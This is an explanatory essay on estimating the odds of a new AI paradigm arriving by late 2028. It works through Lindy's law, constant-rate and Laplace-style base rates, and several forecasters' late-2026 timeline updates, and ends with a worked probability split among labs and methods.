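Most of the candidate methods are untested at frontier scale, so a forecaster can't use them to date the next advance. They can still work out reasonable odds by defining the event, extending the current trend, calculating how often new paradigms have arrived, adjusting that rate for what has changed, and dividing the result among the organisations that might be responsible.

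### Defining the event

Sam Altman of OpenAI has bet that researchers will find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. The bet can't be proven wrong because it sets no deadline and no measure of improvement.

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the bet, put the chance at 64% in April 2026. A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), was at 98% six months earlier. Traders on Manifold asked whether hybrid designs and mixture-of-experts models would count, and this uncertainty may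 explain part of the difference. One trader said Rush would count a mixture-of-experts model if its experts are transformers.

A new training method wouldn't count as a change under either question. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, didn't affect the wager because they are transformers. For the same reason, they don't count towards a yes on Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, where six traders put the chance at 15%.

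Forecasts of advanced AI need equally careful definitions, because two people who name the same year may be predicting different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates the date when a company develops a given system from the dates when it affects the physical world, when AI takes over AI research, and when people lose the ability to change the outcome.

### Extending the trend

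At 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 28 points in two years, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At the pace before reasoning models, it would rise by 12 points.

Time horizons are harder to extrapolate because the forecaster also has to decide what horizon would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised their dates for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 after cutting his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. If ten doublings remained, the faster doubling would save 15 months. The lower requirement removes 1.6 of those doublings (log₂ 3), which saves about six more months.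 By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group called it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

A new method does not always produce a visible jump either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled having seen a reasonable case that much more RL would raise METR's time horizon to about eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

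### Scott Alexander's argument

Some people argue that language models can't become AGI, that AGI therefore needs a new paradigm, and that it must therefore be far away. In May 2026 Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the conclusion doesn't follow even if language models do fall short. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's models:

- neural networks (1950s)
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers (1967)
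- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer and large language models (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
- chain of thought and test-time compute, which produced reasoning models (2024)

He treats the list as a family tree and asks how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and today's models will be. AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. The missing advance would then be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

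To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The chance that the next advance arrives within t years is

chance = t ÷ (age + t)

where age is the time since the last comparable advance. The transformer was nine years old, which gives 3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For deep learning, which was sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years, about as long as those who expect language models to suffice think AGI will take.

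He also doubts that companies would need long to exploit a new paradigm. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers they needed now exist. As long as scaling works, he expects companies to avoid risky alternatives. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. He would therefore extrapolate from language models even if something else eventually replaces them.

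Toby Ord sets out a derivation of the formula in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). It assumes that an advance has a constant but unknown chance of arriving each year. The longer people wait, the more likely it is that the chance is low, and averaging over the possibilities gives approximately this formula. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached it by assuming that we are equally likely to be in the first or second half of any period. He used the same reasoning to give 95% ranges for how long 44 Broadway plays would run, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within their ranges.

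Ord warns that such estimates can be right on average and still be poor. For example, the rule would predict that a 90-year-old will live another 90 years. It works best when a forecaster knows only something's age, and AI forecasters know much more than that.

The formula also supports a weaker claim than Alexander's title, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, suggests. He compares the shortest quarter of the formula's waiting times with the typical forecast of people who expect language models to be enough. The median wait is nine years, and there is a 47% chance (9 ÷ 19) of still waiting after ten. The need for a new paradigm might cause little delay, but his figures make a long delay more likely than a short one.

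### How the choice of landmarks changes the answer

Lindy's law uses only the latest landmark. A forecaster who thinks that advances arrive independently at a constant rate can use several:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models make three arrivals in the 17 years from the start of 2010 to the end of 2026. The rate is 3 ÷ 17, or about 0.18 a year, and the chance of another within three years is 41%. Other choices give very different answers:

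| Landmarks counted | Rule | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only (age 16) | Lindy | 11% | 16% |
| Transformer only (age 9) | Lindy | 18% | 25% |
| Chatbots only (age 4) | Lindy | 33% | 43% |
| Reasoning models only (age 2) | Lindy | 50% | 60% |
| All six in about 70 years | Constant rate | 16% | 23% |
| Three since 2010 | Constant rate | 30% | 41% |
| All four since 2010 | Constant rate | 38% | 51% |

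If reasoning models are the latest paradigm, the chance of a new one reaches 25% in eight months. The Lindy rows can all be right if they describe advances of different sizes, since advances as large as deep learning are rarer than those as large as reasoning models. But the relative sizes are disputed. Epoch AI's analysts thought that reasoning models had plausibly brought a larger gain than the transformer, at least on some tests. Anyone who agrees should count the time since the last transformer-sized advance from 2024, which raises the chance of another within three years from 25% to 60%.

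The two rules are closely related. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula for S arrivals in T years that allows for uncertainty about the rate:

chance = 1 − (1 + t ÷ T)^(−S)

With one arrival, this rule is Lindy's law. With three arrivals in 17 years, it gives a 39% chance of another within three years, slightly below the constant-rate figure. But the 17 years begin with deep learning, so that arrival was certain to be in the sample and is not evidence of how often advances come. Sevilla and Erdil leave out such an arrival and then add an imaginary one, because the formula would otherwise break down when there is little data. Without the imaginary arrival, the two real ones that remain give a 28% chance. Sevilla and Erdil caution that their rule does badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

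### Objections to the base rate

Alexander chose his landmarks in 2026, knowing which ideas had led to today's models. His list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers, in 1986 and introduced the LSTM in 1997. Adding those two raises the 70-year estimate of the chance of an advance within three years from 23% to 29%. Recent advances may also look larger now than they will in twenty years. A forecaster can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by writing down a test for new paradigms before counting. In Alexander's defence, even the least favourable row in the table gives a 16% chance within three years, which is too high to dismiss as "not worth worrying about".

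Ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI is beginning to help them, so he expects new paradigms to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. He gives no figures for either effect, but Ord's mathematics shows how much they could matter. If the underlying yearly chance changes as a power b of the time since the last advance, the rule becomes

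chance = 1 − (age ÷ (age + t))^(1 + b)

If the yearly chance of another advance like the transformer stays constant (b = 0), the chance of one within three years is 25%. If ideas get harder to find and the yearly chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time (b = −0.5), the three-year chance is 13%. If extra researchers make the yearly chance rise in proportion to time (b = 1), the three-year chance is 44%.

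A forecaster who extends the capability trend and then uses the base rate to add gains from the next paradigm may count the same progress twice. The steep trend since 2024 began with reasoning models, so extending it may already assume that other new methods will arrive. If none arrives, the forecast may be too optimistic.

Alexander replies that companies turn to new paradigms when the old one stops delivering, so the trend continues. Reasoning models partly support this, because OpenAI had them ready when its pretraining stalled. But capability then grew more than twice as fast as before, rather than staying on trend. Alexander's own list also includes a 43-year gap, so a replacement can arrive very late. AGI may need more than one new paradigm. Hassabis expected one or two big breakthroughs, and at a rate of three in 17 years, the chance of two within three years is only about 10%.

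### Forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel publicly shortened his forecasts for advanced AI in late 2026. In July 2025, he had said on the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he predicted that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

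METR's findings at Anthropic influenced him, as did OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents. The heaviest tenth of users went from spending about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. But much of his argument rests on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school contest problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

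Patel accepts that current models are much better at settling questions than at asking new ones. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't need a theory of why. Trying enormous numbers of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very productive. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified attention as a useful technique.

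If new paradigms are mostly untried combinations, AI could make them more frequent. But the right combination is easy to find after somebody has shown that it works, and the models in Epoch AI's October test could not reliably find it beforehand. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to the related doubt that researchers lack good measures of general progress. He points to loss on unseen text for pretraining, and to measures that would suit any paradigm, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

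Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the base-rate formula above, is less convinced than Kokotajlo that AI could keep accelerating its own research with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they discuss a scenario in which AI makes something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

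In the meantime, Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI automates AI research, weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will soon disappear. The acceleration would then produce the new learning methods that many sceptics think it needs in order to start.

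Kokotajlo's colleagues have moved in the same direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every forecaster in the group thought AI able to replace a company's human researchers was likely to arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. The group calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

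The group's earlier predictions erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. Errors in both directions within a year are a reason to spread the probability over a very wide range of dates, as Ord's *Broad Timelines* advises.

### A worked forecast to December 2028

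Suppose a forecaster wants to know what will drive AI progress over the next two years. The possible answers need definitions that don't overlap:

- **New paradigm:** a method not in general use in December 2026 makes a scaling curve steeper or opens a new place to spend compute. It gives a compute-efficiency gain of at least 10× on a broad set of tests, and at least two competing companies adopt it.
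- **Many optimisations:** no method qualifies, and better methods and data account for most of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms.
- **More scale:** no method qualifies, and physical training compute accounts for most of that growth.

The 10× threshold matches Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models, so the three arrivals since 2010 are a reasonable starting point. At that rate, the chance of another within two years is 30%. But rivals need time to adopt the method and analysts need time to measure it, so it probably has to appear in the first 18 months to count, which lowers the chance to 23%.

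AI assistance pushes the other way. By the AI Futures Project's calculation from METR's report, AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, though much of the help was with coding, debugging and tuning. Allowing half of that increase for the discovery of new methods multiplies the arrival rate by 1.35:

chance = 1 − e^(−0.176 × 1.5 × 1.35) = 30%

The same adjustments would give about 16% if the starting point were all six landmarks and about 50% if it were reasoning models alone, so the 30% estimate is a judgement with a wide range around it.

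How to divide the other 70% between scale and optimisation depends on how fast training efficiency improves. If training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, compute accounts for 56% of the combined growth. If efficiency improves 10× a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, compute accounts for only 38%. The modest training budgets of most 2026 Claude models are also evidence for optimisation, while OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs is evidence for scale. A reasonable division is 40% for many optimisations and 30% for more scale.

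The likely sources of a new paradigm follow from the launch record, in which every major product came from a company with a strong base model of its own. Computing power is also concentrated. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The table divides the 30% according to who first shows the method working at scale:

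| Source | Chance | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | Introduced reasoning models and funds long-term research |
| Google DeepMind | 7% | Has published many of the ideas behind past launches |
| Anthropic | 7% | Has led on capability since mid-2026 and uses AI heavily in research |
| Chinese companies | 4% | Test new architectures openly, but with less compute |
| Anyone else | 4% | Could demonstrate a method but would struggle to scale it |

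The differences between the first three are too small to rely on. The original idea could easily come from somewhere else, and it may already be published, as attention was before the transformer and chain-of-thought prompting was before o1.

Learning after deployment might get 10 of the 30 points, because it would create a new use for compute and several groups are working on it. New architectures and pretraining methods might get 8, and learning mainly from experience might get 4. World models might get 2, since success in robotics alone would not meet the requirement for broad gains. The remaining 6 are for something not on the list.

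### Observations that should move the odds

| Observation by the end of 2027 | New paradigm | Many optimisations | More scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method's advantage keeps growing in tests up to 10^25 FLOP | Up | Down | Down |
| New models have much lower loss than older ones at equal training compute, without one dominant method | Down | Up | Down |
| New models stay on the old curve of loss against compute | Down | Down | Up |
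| AI invents a training method as good as a recent human one it has not seen | Up | Up | Down |
| A model learns unfamiliar games with as little practice as a person | Up | Down | Down |

The last observation is stricter than Erdil's prediction about Steam, because a model could beat every game by playing each one a million times, without learning as efficiently as people do.

A slowdown in the capability index would be harder to interpret. If gains fell back to 6 points a year, existing methods would probably be nearing their limits. On Alexander's account, companies would then put more effort into finding a replacement, so the odds of a new paradigm should rise even as the forecast for near-term progress falls.

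The forecaster can also decide in advance how far each observation should move the odds. Take the first row, and suppose that public evidence of this kind has a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if a new paradigm is going to qualify, and a 10% chance if not. The starting odds are 30 to 70. Seeing the evidence multiplies them by five:

(30 ÷ 70) × (50 ÷ 10) = 2.14, or a 68% chance

If no such evidence appears, multiplying the odds by 50 ÷ 90 lowers the chance to 19%. The chance shouldn't fall much further, because companies can keep a new method secret until they launch it, as OpenAI did with o1.
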